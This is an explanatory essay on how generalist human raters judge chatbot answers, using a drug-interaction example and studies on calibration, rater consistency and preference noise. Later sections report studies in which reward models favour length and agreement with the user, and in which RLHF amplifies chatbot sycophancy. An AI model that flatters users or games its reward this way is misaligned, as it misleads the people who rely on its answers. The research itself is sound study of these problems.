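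The AI judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also differed from people most on length and vagueness. Since companies also use AI judges to rank answers, these two studies suggest that human raters aren't solely to blame for wordy, heavily formatted chatbots. But the studies don't show that generalists can reliably judge answers about drug interactions, because a rater who is indifferent to bullet points can still believe a confident explanation.

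### Style has value too

Users have good reason to care about style. A user in pain may miss a warning about ibuprofen in the middle of a long paragraph, and then a correct answer helps them no more than a wrong one. Google likewise defends partial ratings on the grounds that people can usefully judge the parts of an answer they understand.

Raters can judge some qualities better than others. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with versions that language models had revised. They tended to prefer the revised versions, most strongly for clarity and excitement. All of them called the task challenging because most of the questions were subjective, though they made an exception for clarity. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some clearly favoured the human texts and others the revised ones.

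A company can therefore reasonably ask a generalist whether Answer D is clear. Asking whether it seems trustworthy is riskier, because a generalist who can't check the medicine will judge by the tone. Only someone who knows the facts can tell whether an answer is as confident as it should be, so a score for confidence belongs with accuracy, not style. A pharmacist might want Answer C to be firmer, since the interaction with ibuprofen is well known and "probably" understates the certainty. On a question where the evidence is uncertain, "probably" would be appropriate.

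### Separate scores for style and accuracy

Asking for separate accuracy and style scores may not solve the problem, because style can still affect the accuracy score if the same generalist gives both. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers a separate question about factual errors, and a confident tone still led them to find fewer.

In another test, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as more likely to contain factual errors and to contradict itself, although neither depends on which prompt the answer appears under. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because raters scored the misplaced answer lower than the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression that influences every later score.

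The two scores are less likely to influence each other if different people give them, as Coyne proposes. For the ibuprofen question, the pharmacist's accuracy score would also cover whether the confidence is justified.

The company must also avoid recombining the accuracy and style scores. Suppose one answer includes a necessary warning about kidney disease and another omits it, and the pharmacist gives them 5 and 4 for accuracy. If the generalist gives them 3 and 5 for style, the totals are 8 and 9, and the answer without the warning wins. To prevent this, the company could compare accuracy first and use style only to choose between answers that are equally accurate.

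In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged notes by a human and by an AI on language that demeans disabled people. When they scored the notes sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally. When they gave an overall preference, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the human and the rest had no preference. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the AI's style and structure. If they are right, style and structure gave the AI an advantage in the overall choice but not in the sentence scores. But the two sets of notes were about equally good, so the study can't show whether sentence scores would also have revealed that one set was worse.

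Wu and Aji propose ranking models separately on several dimensions instead of combining them into one score. They report that this significantly improved AI judges' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* calls for a separate rubric for expert judgments of accuracy and safety. None of these studies made the most useful comparison, in which one group of raters would give each answer to a specialist prompt a single overall score, while in a second group generalists would rate the same answers for style and specialists would rate them for accuracy. Both sets of ratings would then be checked against the facts.

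If a company can't afford that split, it can at least have raters look for errors before they give an overall score. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores matched the marked errors more closely when the same people had first gone through the list of error types. Some of that match is unavoidable when one person gives both ratings. The overall score can also reflect only the errors the rater noticed, so a generalist who believed Answer D's explanation would go through the whole list and still give the answer a high score.

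## Can raters, or the project, tell when a rating is a guess?

A generalist who believes Answer D's incorrect explanation of why ibuprofen and apixaban don't interact will vote for D without realizing it is a guess. Another generalist may have no idea which answer is right and knowingly guess D because it is longer. The company receives the same vote from both. Asking raters how sure they are might reveal the second generalist's guess, but the first would report being sure.

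### How well raters know their own limits

A rater is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. (Data companies also call some of their training sessions "calibration", which is unrelated.) The invented figures below are for two raters who each judged 300 pairs of medical answers and said how sure they were of each choice.

| Stated confidence | Number of ratings | Right, rater 1 | Right, rater 2 |
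|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure | 100 | 90 | 65 |
| 70% sure | 100 | 71 | 60 |
| 50% sure (a pure guess) | 100 | 49 | 52 |

Rater 1 is well calibrated. Rater 2 is overconfident, since only 65 of the 100 ratings they marked "90% sure" were right. Rater 2's confidence is still somewhat useful, because the ratings they were surest of were right most often, and a company that knew these figures could treat "90%" as "65%". A rater who always says "60% sure" and is right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but less helpful, because their confidence never shows which ratings a specialist should check. A company needs the right answers to make such a table, and it doesn't have them for most specialist prompts.

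Quizzes are easier to study because the researcher has the answer key. Gadiraju (2017), in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, gave logic questions to 2,000 workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker answered 15 questions at one of eight school grade levels, then estimated their own score, the other workers' average score and their own rank. Gadiraju excluded the roughly 13% who failed any of three attention checks. Among the rest, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated themselves by about 30 percentile points on average, while the top quarter underestimated themselves by about 4.

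As the questions got harder, even the top quarter tended more towards overestimating themselves. A rater who knows their limits on everyday prompts may therefore misjudge them on medical ones. The top quarter also overestimated other workers' scores, by about 17 points, compared with about 9 points for the bottom quarter. A pharmacist who writes a project's instructions could make the same mistake and assume every rater knows that ibuprofen affects bleeding.

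These workers estimated their total score, though, not their confidence in each answer. Someone who overestimates their total can still sense which answers are likely to be wrong, and that is the ability a rating project mostly needs.

Gadiraju also found that, for two ordinary jobs, choosing workers by both their test score and how accurately they had assessed themselves gave better results than an existing method of selection. The improvement was over 15% for labelling the sentiment of texts and 6% for checking images. A company could copy this by asking applicants to guess their score on a medical test before they see it, though it would still need such a test.

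### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

Psychologists call the pattern in Gadiraju's data the Dunning-Kruger effect, after a 1999 paper in which Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported four studies of about 350 students at Cornell University. They argued that the skills needed to solve a maths problem are often the same skills needed to check the solution, so people who lack them make mistakes and fail to notice them. The ibuprofen question fits this explanation, because a rater who doesn't know how the two drugs interact can't spot the flaw in Answer D's argument.

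But a similar pattern can appear without this explanation. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses that they are a little above average, at the 60th percentile. People in the top quarter are at about the 87.5th percentile on average, so they underestimate themselves by about 27.5 points. People in the bottom quarter are at about the 12.5th, so they overestimate themselves by about 47.5 points and look the most overconfident, even though everyone made the same guess.

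Luck adds to the effect. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so an estimate based on their usual performance looks too high. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping people by their scores on one test and comparing their estimates with their scores on a second.

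Regression to the mean doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern. Psychologists still dispute how much of the rest comes from weak performers being worse at judging their own answers, and how much from everyone sensibly guessing close to the average when they have little evidence. Gadiraju's study doesn't settle this.

Both explanations are a problem for a company that wants to use raters' stated confidence. If weak raters can't see their mistakes, their confidence is misleading, and if everyone guesses close to the average, confidence does little to identify the weak raters. Knowing which explanation is right matters more for choosing a remedy. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes that Kruger and Dunning largely corrected the misjudgments with a training session that raised people's skills. A short session may be enough to teach people to solve logic puzzles, but learning pharmacology takes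 years.

### Counting confident votes more heavily

Suppose two raters choose Answer C and say they are 60% sure, while a third chooses Answer D and is 95% sure. If the raters err independently, the first two votes each give odds of 1.5 to 1 for C, or 2.25 to 1 together. The third gives odds of 19 to 1 for D, so a vote weighted by confidence chooses D by more than 8 to 1. But if the third rater is right only 60% of the time on such questions, the combined odds should be 1.5 to 1 for C, the answer a simple majority would have chosen.

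*Modelling Cognitive Bias in Crowdsourcing Systems* (Saab, Elhajj and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of combining answers: a plain vote, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote among only the most confident people, and a vote weighted by competence. The two methods based on confidence did worse than the other two. But the mathematical model assumes the Dunning-Kruger effect, so the result partly follows from that assumption about how badly people judge themselves. *Design and Evaluation of Crowd-sourcing Platforms Based on Users Confidence Judgments* (2022) cites the same finding from an earlier model, and adds that few crowdsourcing systems use people's confidence at all.

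Raters may also hide their doubts, because a worker paid per answer gains nothing by admitting them. For this reason, Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that rewards workers for skipping questions they are unsure about.

None of these calibration results comes from people rating chatbot answers. Gadiraju used logic questions, and Saab and colleagues mainly used a model. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people did rate chatbot answers to coding prompts and marked their confidence as low, medium or high. But the researchers told them to judge which answer suited a described user, not which was correct, so their confidence can't be checked against a right answer. The quizzes make it reasonable to infer that generalists are overconfident on specialist prompts, especially since overconfidence grew with difficulty, but these studies didn't measure that.

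### Tests that don't rely on the rater's word

A project can also check the ratings themselves. The table shows how four kinds of rater would probably do if tested with pairs like Answers C and D.

| Rater | Question with a known answer | Same pair shown again | Time taken | Written reason | Agreement with generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Wrong half the time | Changes their vote half the time | Often very short | Empty or generic | Low |
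| Always picks the longer, neater answer | Wrong if the false answer is neater | Same vote | Normal | Praises the detail | High |
| Believes Answer D's argument | Wrong | Same vote | Normal or long | Repeats the argument | High |
| Pharmacist | Right | Same vote | Sometimes very short | Mentions the added bleeding risk | Low |

The project can clearly tell the pharmacist from the rater who believes D only by using the question with a known answer or by having someone who knows the medicine read the written reasons.

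A gold question is an item with a known answer, hidden among ordinary tasks. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used such items to choose raters to judge how confident chatbot answers sounded. For each language, 15 people who reported advanced proficiency rated 15 answers that the researchers had already coded. The researchers kept the six most accurate people, then chose three of those based on how long they had taken.

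This worked as a test because a fluent reader can tell how certain a sentence sounds. But a pharmacist would have to write the gold answer for the ibuprofen question. A rater who gets that question right may still know nothing about tax or even about other drugs, so a project that rates answers in many fields needs gold questions in each of them.

Easy gold questions test only attention. Gadiraju's attention checks removed the workers who weren't reading, but those who passed still answered only 29% of the hardest set of logic questions correctly, compared with 78% of the easiest. A medical project that checks raters with instructions like "select the third option" will also pass raters who are attentive but don't know the medicine.

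The number of gold questions matters too. If a project uses ten questions with two options each and requires eight right answers, a rater who guesses on every question will pass about 5% of the time. But a rater who is right 75% of the time will pass only about 53% of the time, so the test removes most guessers but doesn't reliably sort the remaining raters.

**Expert checks and repeated items.** A company can have a specialist rate a sample of each rater's work, or it can show the rater some of the same items twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared these two methods mathematically. In their model, a rater treats a share of the comparisons carefully, written *η*, and flips a coin on the rest. If *c* measures how clear the comparisons are, the chance that the rater agrees with the expert is

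$$\frac{1 + c\eta}{2}$$

*c* is only 0.04 when 60% of careful people would choose A and the expert is 60% likely to choose it, but 0.81 when both figures are 95%. For repeated items, the formula replaces clarity with how often a careful rater changes their mind. The last row below assumes that this happens 5% of the time.

| Expected agreement | Rater careful every time | Rater careful 80% of the time |
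|---|---|---|
| With an expert, on close comparisons | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| With an expert, on clear comparisons | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| With their own earlier rating | 95.0% | 86.0% |

When two responses are close in quality, even an expert can hardly tell a rater who guesses from one who doesn't. Liu and colleagues estimated that on three of four public datasets, a company would need to check roughly 100 to 500 ratings per rater to reach a reasonable error rate, even under very favourable assumptions. They point out that a company that can afford that many expert checks could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but would then have to work out how to check the experts.

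Liu and colleagues make a convincing case for repeated items on matters of taste, where two careful people can disagree and neither is wrong. Their case is weaker for specialist prompts. They mention lack of expertise as a cause of bad ratings, but their model doesn't account for a careful rater who doesn't know the subject. A rater who is always persuaded by the exact timetable would give the same rating twice and score as fully careful.

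The expert check would catch this person, because the medical question has a clear answer. But suppose Answer D is so persuasive that careful generalists choose C only 30% of the time, while a pharmacist chooses it 95% of the time. Then *c* is −0.36, and a generalist who is careful every time agrees with the pharmacist 32% of the time, while one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues consider it unlikely that raters and experts would disagree on most comparisons. They are probably right about everyday prompts, but a set of specialist prompts with polished wrong answers could be an exception.

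A very short response time shows that the rater can't have read a long answer, but a rater can take a normal amount of time and still not understand it. Time limits can also flag the wrong people. In a second study, Gadiraju invited the top and bottom quarters of workers back to the same questions and showed them how everyone had answered the first time. The top quarter finished about four minutes faster than before, while the bottom quarter saved less than a minute and a half, which could be due to chance. A project that treated a sudden increase in speed as a sign of guessing would have suspected the better workers. A cardiologist who rejects Answer B at a glance could look suspicious too.

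HelpSteer3's raters must give a short reason for each ranking, whereas the six people in *From Feelings to Metrics* gave none. On a medical prompt, a reason such as "more detailed and better organised" is a useful warning because it contains nothing about the medicine. But a rater who believed Answer D can write that the two drugs "work through different mechanisms", which is true and sounds informed. A reviewer needs medical knowledge to see that it doesn't support the conclusion. Some contractors also have a chatbot write their comments, which are then little evidence of what the rater knew.

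### Estimating the truth and the raters together

Comparing raters with one another costs less than gold questions because nobody has to know the right answers. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. As Saab and colleagues describe it, the model estimates the raters' quality and the correct answers together. It starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, uses that guess to estimate how often each rater errs, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

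Suppose three raters judge whether each of 30 medical answers is accurate. These are the invented votes:

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Number of answers | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | 17 | Accurate |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate | 1 | Accurate |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | 1 | Accurate |
| Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | 1 | Accurate |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | 1 | Inaccurate |
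| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate | 4 | Inaccurate |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | 4 | Inaccurate |
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | 1 | Inaccurate |

The first guess, taken from the majority vote, is that 20 answers are accurate and 10 are inaccurate. Measured against that guess, rater 1 caught nine of the 10 inaccurate answers, and raters 2 and 3 each caught six. Each rater also rejected one of the 20 accurate answers, a false alarm rate of 5%.

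Now take the answer in the second row, which rater 1 called inaccurate and the other two called accurate. The model asks how probable these three votes would be in each case, and multiplies by the overall share of accurate or inaccurate answers:

$$\text{if accurate: } \tfrac{20}{30} \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.030$$

$$\text{if inaccurate: } \tfrac{10}{30} \times 0.90 \times 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.048$$

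The probability that the answer is inaccurate is 0.048 divided by the sum of the two, or about 61%. After one round, then, the model's result matches rater 1's rating rather than the majority's, because raters 2 and 3 often miss errors and rater 1 rarely raises a false alarm. The next round uses these probabilities in place of the majority vote. Rater 1's estimated false alarm rate falls to about 3%, and the probability that the answer is inaccurate rises to about 79%.

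The model keeps separate error rates for accurate and inaccurate answers, which helps with generalists who approve almost everything. Their "accurate" ratings carry little information, but their rare "inaccurate" ratings may carry a lot. A consistent bias can even be useful once the project knows about it. Saab and colleagues cite Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), who separate errors a project can reverse from those it can't. For example, a rater who always swaps two labels gives as much information as one who never does.

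Like Condorcet's theorem, the model assumes that raters err independently. That assumption fails when generalists fall for the same polished answers. Suppose a pharmacist and two generalists judge another 30 answers. All three judge 20 correctly, approving 15 and rejecting five. The other 10 are wrong but persuasive, like Answer D. The pharmacist rejects all 10, but both generalists approve them.

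The majority vote now labels 25 answers accurate and five inaccurate. Measured against that guess, the generalists have made no mistakes, while the pharmacist has rejected 10 of the 25 "accurate" answers, a false alarm rate of 40%. The model therefore keeps all 10 wrong answers labeled as accurate, and further rounds don't change this. It also ranks the pharmacist as the worst of the three raters, with estimates that look precise. Adding more such generalists wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't with a majority vote.

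A few gold questions can correct the model. If the company knows that three of the 10 persuasive answers are wrong and holds those labels fixed, the model accounts for the generalists sometimes approving wrong answers together. Repeating the same calculation until the numbers settle gives each of the other seven answers about a 64% probability of being inaccurate. But the gold questions must include wrong answers that look right, and someone with medical knowledge has to find them.

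### Ratings without an opinion

A rater may also submit a rating without having any view of the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers have worked hard on combining ratings but rarely ask whether the ratings express preferences at all. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse. He found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

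Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a scale from no opinion to a stable preference. In between are preferences that raters form on the spot, based on whatever they happen to notice. A separate category covers measurement faults, such as a confusing task or a rater who didn't read the answer.

One proposal is to test a rater's consistency in four ways. A project can show the same item at different times, ask for the same thing in different words, reverse the order of two answers, or compare the rater's scores on several items that involve the same value. A rater with a stable preference should be consistent on all four tests. None of them detects raters who consistently apply different meanings of a word, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

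For the first test, the researchers used PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases by probable cause.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
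| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be good, scored 63 and 85 |

The sorting depended on the researchers' interpretation. They put greetings under "no opinion" because they couldn't think of a preference that a greeting might involve, so it isn't surprising that every greeting ended up there. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so these figures can't show how common such ratings are.

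Eight of the 44 cases involved factual questions, and the researchers classified seven of those as "no opinion". That label fits factual questions poorly, because a rater who scores a correct explanation 89 one day and 15 another may not know whether it is correct. A specialist could supply that knowledge, but no one can supply a missing preference about something like a greeting.

The researchers also counted how often people scored similar items inconsistently. In PRISM, this happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). The chatbot's replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so in the rest the person may have had good reason to give different scores.

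For the second test, they used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts were users' requests, not chatbot answers. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts to study disagreement, so the data probably show more of it than ordinary ratings would.

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. When one person rated both prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical terms.

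### The 18.6% result

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the spread of each person's scores within a theme with the spread across random groups of prompts. People whose scores varied less within themes counted as more consistent, and they rated the prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. So in these data, inconsistency went with more lenient ratings rather than canceling out as random error would.

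The researchers then simulated a project with five raters per prompt, in which a prompt counts as harmful if most of the five score it above 50. In an appendix, they report how many of the 150 verdicts changed when they sampled from only half the raters instead of all of them: 17 with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure of 18.6% probably adds the two comparisons. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters would have changed only 17 verdicts, or 11.3%, which is still enough to matter.

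The measure may also penalise good raters, because prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater might score a question about avoiding self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95, and so look less consistent than a less attentive rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90. Ghafouri and colleagues compare each person with their own usual variation, which corrects for people who use the whole scale, but not for people who make finer distinctions within a theme.

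Their practical advice is more reliable than the headline figure. The lightest version of their method repeats 5% to 8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. The earlier calculation suggests that someone who flips coins would match their own votes on about 10 of 20 repeats, and a careful rater on about 19, so 20 repeats would be enough to expose the coin-flipper. The company can't easily find such people in advance, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

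The researchers also recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. If many raters choose it on the same kind of prompt, the company learns where it needs specialists or clearer instructions.

These data mainly concern values, such as how harmful a request is, rather than specialist facts, but the three equivalent pairs suggest that knowledge may matter too. Large differences were much more common for the prompts about the reactor (24.2%) and about finding weaknesses in software (22.2%) than for two simple questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5.0%). A generalist may not recognise that two technical requests are equivalent. Three pairs can't establish this, and the prompts differed in other ways, but a company could test it cheaply by showing raters the ibuprofen question once with the drugs' generic names and again, some time later, with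 the brand names Nurofen and Eliquis. A pharmacist would give the same rating both times, while a generalist who reacted to the wording might not. The test would miss a generalist who had accepted Answer D's argument and looked up the brand names, because that rater would give the same wrong rating both times.

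## What do wrong ratings do to the reward model and the chatbot?

If a project doesn't catch the generalist who believes Answer D, that rater's vote enters the training data, where one wrong vote among thousands hardly matters. The damage depends on how many votes are wrong and whether they lean the same way, because a reward model can average out errors in both directions but will learn a consistent bias.

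### When raters guess at random

Suppose a rater knows the answer to a share *k* of comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. The rater gets all the known comparisons right and half of the others, so their accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

Liu and colleagues use the same model for careless raters, except that *k* measures a rater's care instead of knowledge. A rater with a *k* of 0.3 is right 65% of the time.

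That figure makes the ratings look more useful than they are, because coin flips would be right 50% of the time. If two answers are nearly equal in quality, an informed rater might choose A 55% of the time, five points above chance. If 70% of the votes are coin flips, A gets 51.5%, only 1.5 points above chance, so guessing has shrunk the signal by the factor *k*.

A smaller lean takes many more votes to detect. The share of votes for A varies by chance, with a standard error of about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of votes. For the lean to be twice the standard error, a company needs 400 votes from informed raters, or about 4,400 from raters who know 30% of the answers. That is about 11 times as many votes, because the number needed grows by a factor of 1/*k*², where *k* is the share of answers the raters know.

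| Share of answers the rater knows (*k*) | Accuracy | Ratings needed, compared with a rater who always knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 100 |

This can make generalist ratings cost more overall than a specialist's. At the rates in Mercor's listings, a ten-minute rating cost about $8 from a generalist and $58 from a psychiatrist, but eleven generalist ratings cost about $90. If the psychiatrist always knows the answer, the generalist is the cheaper choice only when the generalist's *k* is above roughly 0.38.

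Random guessing also affects which qualities carry the most weight in the reward model. If 90% of informed raters would prefer A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of about 2.2 in reward. With a *k* of 0.3, only 62% of votes go to A, and its lead falls to about 0.5. Generalists can still judge layout well, and if their ratings on thousands of everyday prompts have led the reward model to add 0.6 for neat headings, B's headings are enough to put it ahead. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes this pattern in real reward models, which often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness, and attributes it partly to gaps in raters' knowledge.

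### When most raters make the same mistake

If three raters judge the same comparison independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Number of raters | Majority right, if each is right 65% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% |
| 3 | 72% | 35% |
| 5 | 76% | 32% |
| 11 | 85% | 25% |

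If three in ten raters know about ibuprofen and apixaban, and six in seven of the others choose Answer D, the wrong answer, then only 40% of raters choose correctly. With the same three in ten informed, adding raters starts to do harm once more than 71% of the uninformed prefer the wrong answer, because most raters overall are then wrong.

A reward model does something like majority voting even when each comparison has only one rating, because it generalises across similar prompts. If generalists guess at random on a thousand questions about drug interactions, their ratings mostly cancel out and the reward model learns little about interactions. But if they consistently choose the answer with a dosing schedule, the model learns to score dosing schedules highly, even for drugs no rater saw.

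### From a biased reward to a biased chatbot

Training can then make the chatbot's answers more biased than they were before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning in which each answer's new probability depends on its old probability and its reward:

$$P_{\text{new}} \propto P_{\text{old}} \times e^{s \times \text{reward}}$$

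Here *s* is how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards. Suppose the chatbot initially gives answers like D 20% of the time and like C 80%. The invented figures below show what happens under three reward models.

| Reward model | C's lead over D | Answers like D, *s* = 1 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed raters | 1.0 | 8% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Many random guesses | 0.3 | 16% | 9% | 1% |
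| Most raters misled | −0.4 | 27% | 45% | 93% |

Random guessing slows the chatbot's improvement, but harder training makes up for it. If most raters were misled, harder training makes the chatbot worse. The reward gap is exact in this idealised case, but real training on many random guesses could also push the chatbot towards accidental quirks of the reward model.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. One cause they propose resembles the ibuprofen case, in that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that confirms it, without any wish to flatter.

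To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others.

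In that experiment, a tilted reward predicted worse answers, but the researchers couldn't tell where the tilt came from because they studied finished reward models and had no record of what the raters knew.

### Expertise that varies by topic

The calculations so far gave each rater one level of knowledge, but a pharmacist might know 95% of the answers about drugs and 5% of those about contract law. A project that puts her at 50% overall will trust her too little on apixaban and too much on contracts. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make reliability depend on the comparison as well as the rater:

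$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{\beta(A,B)\, r_A}}{e^{\beta(A,B)\, r_A} + e^{\beta(A,B)\, r_B}}$$

The function *β*(*A*, *B*) measures how reliable the rater is on this pair. When it equals 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When it equals 0, the rater chooses at random. If A's true reward is 0.8 higher than B's, a rater with a *β* of 1 chooses A 69% of the time, and a rater with a *β* of 0.3 chooses it 56% of the time. A negative *β* would describe a rater who tends to find the worse answer more persuasive. With the same difference in reward, a rater with a *β* of −0.5 chooses A 40% of the time.

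Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested how much ignoring these differences hurts training in two standard simulations, one of balancing a pole on a moving cart and one of making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated raters, whom the paper calls teachers, compared short stretches of behaviour, and each was most reliable in a different range of situations. Each comparison went either to a random teacher or to the one with the highest *β* for it. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation.

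| How the program chose a teacher | Balancing the pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The most reliable teacher for the comparison | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The gain on walking is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain on balancing could be luck, because the runs varied a lot and there were only five of each, although the paper calls both gains significant.

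The researchers also looked at comparisons that fall between specialties, where no teacher is reliable. Choosing pairs of similar clips, so that one teacher could judge both, raised the average reward slightly for walking, to 950, but lowered it for balancing, to 580. Perhaps the program learned less from similar pairs. Chatbots have the same problem, since a question about apixaban and a difficult tooth extraction may need both a cardiologist and a dentist.

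The experiment differed from a real rating project in several ways. The teachers were formulas, and the tasks were simple control problems that involved no language. The program was given each teacher's *β*, which no company knows about its raters, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that estimating it looks hard. The teachers' *β* never fell below zero, so at worst they chose at random and never tended to favor the worse option. The experiment therefore shows how much routing could help when the routing is perfect and the unqualified raters' mistakes are random.

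### Adding wrong preferences on purpose

For language models, researchers usually start with ratings they treat as correct, reverse some of them and measure how much worse the trained model performs. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for conversations with an assistant. They used a large reward model to label which of two answers was better, then made 5% to 50% of the preferences wrong. They trained a smaller model on these preferences with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model, and counted how often its answers beat the starting model's.

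When fewer than 30% of preferences were wrong, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% error, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse. A rater with a *k* of 0.3 gets 35% of preferences wrong, so a project full of such raters would be close to the range where the win rate falls steeply.

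Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: reversing preferences at random, reversing them more often when two answers were close, and adding random errors to the scores. All three did about equal harm at the same rate, so they conclude that the harm depends on the error rate, not the type. But none of the three consistently favours a feature such as length or confidence, so the conclusion doesn't extend to raters who keep falling for Answer D. The experiment's judge was also a reward model trained on ordinary human preferences. If those raters liked persuasive mistakes, the experiment counted some of them as correct.

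*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the coin-flipping rater, in which half the training labels were replaced with random ones (a *k* of 0.5). The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a public test, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With every label random, it was 53.2%, near chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels were wrong, and the reward model still improved with more data along a similar curve. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out, as the simple calculation predicts.

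A company might not notice the damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's public preference data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the 160,800 training pairs. These are the results for the smaller model, tested on pairs with unswapped labels:

| Training pairs swapped | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
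|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Accuracy measures only which answer got the higher reward. The average gap between the two rewards shrank much faster than accuracy fell. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The simple formula gives 25% for close comparisons, which is between those two figures.

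Wu then used the smaller models, or similar ones, to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean reward model. The more labels were wrong, the less the selection helped, and with 50% wrong it did no better than picking at random. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a company that watched only those scores would think the chatbot was improving.

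Systematic error would be even harder to detect this way. If the same generalists rate both the training pairs and the test pairs, a reward model that has learned their mistake will agree with them more often, so its measured accuracy will go up.

Wu also found that reward models trained on swapped labels relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Even with half the labels swapped, longer answers tended to rank higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). Swapping half the labels makes them pure noise, so the model can't have learned this preference from them, and it must come from something else in the model or its training. These results suggest that random errors about content can leave the reward model relying on style.

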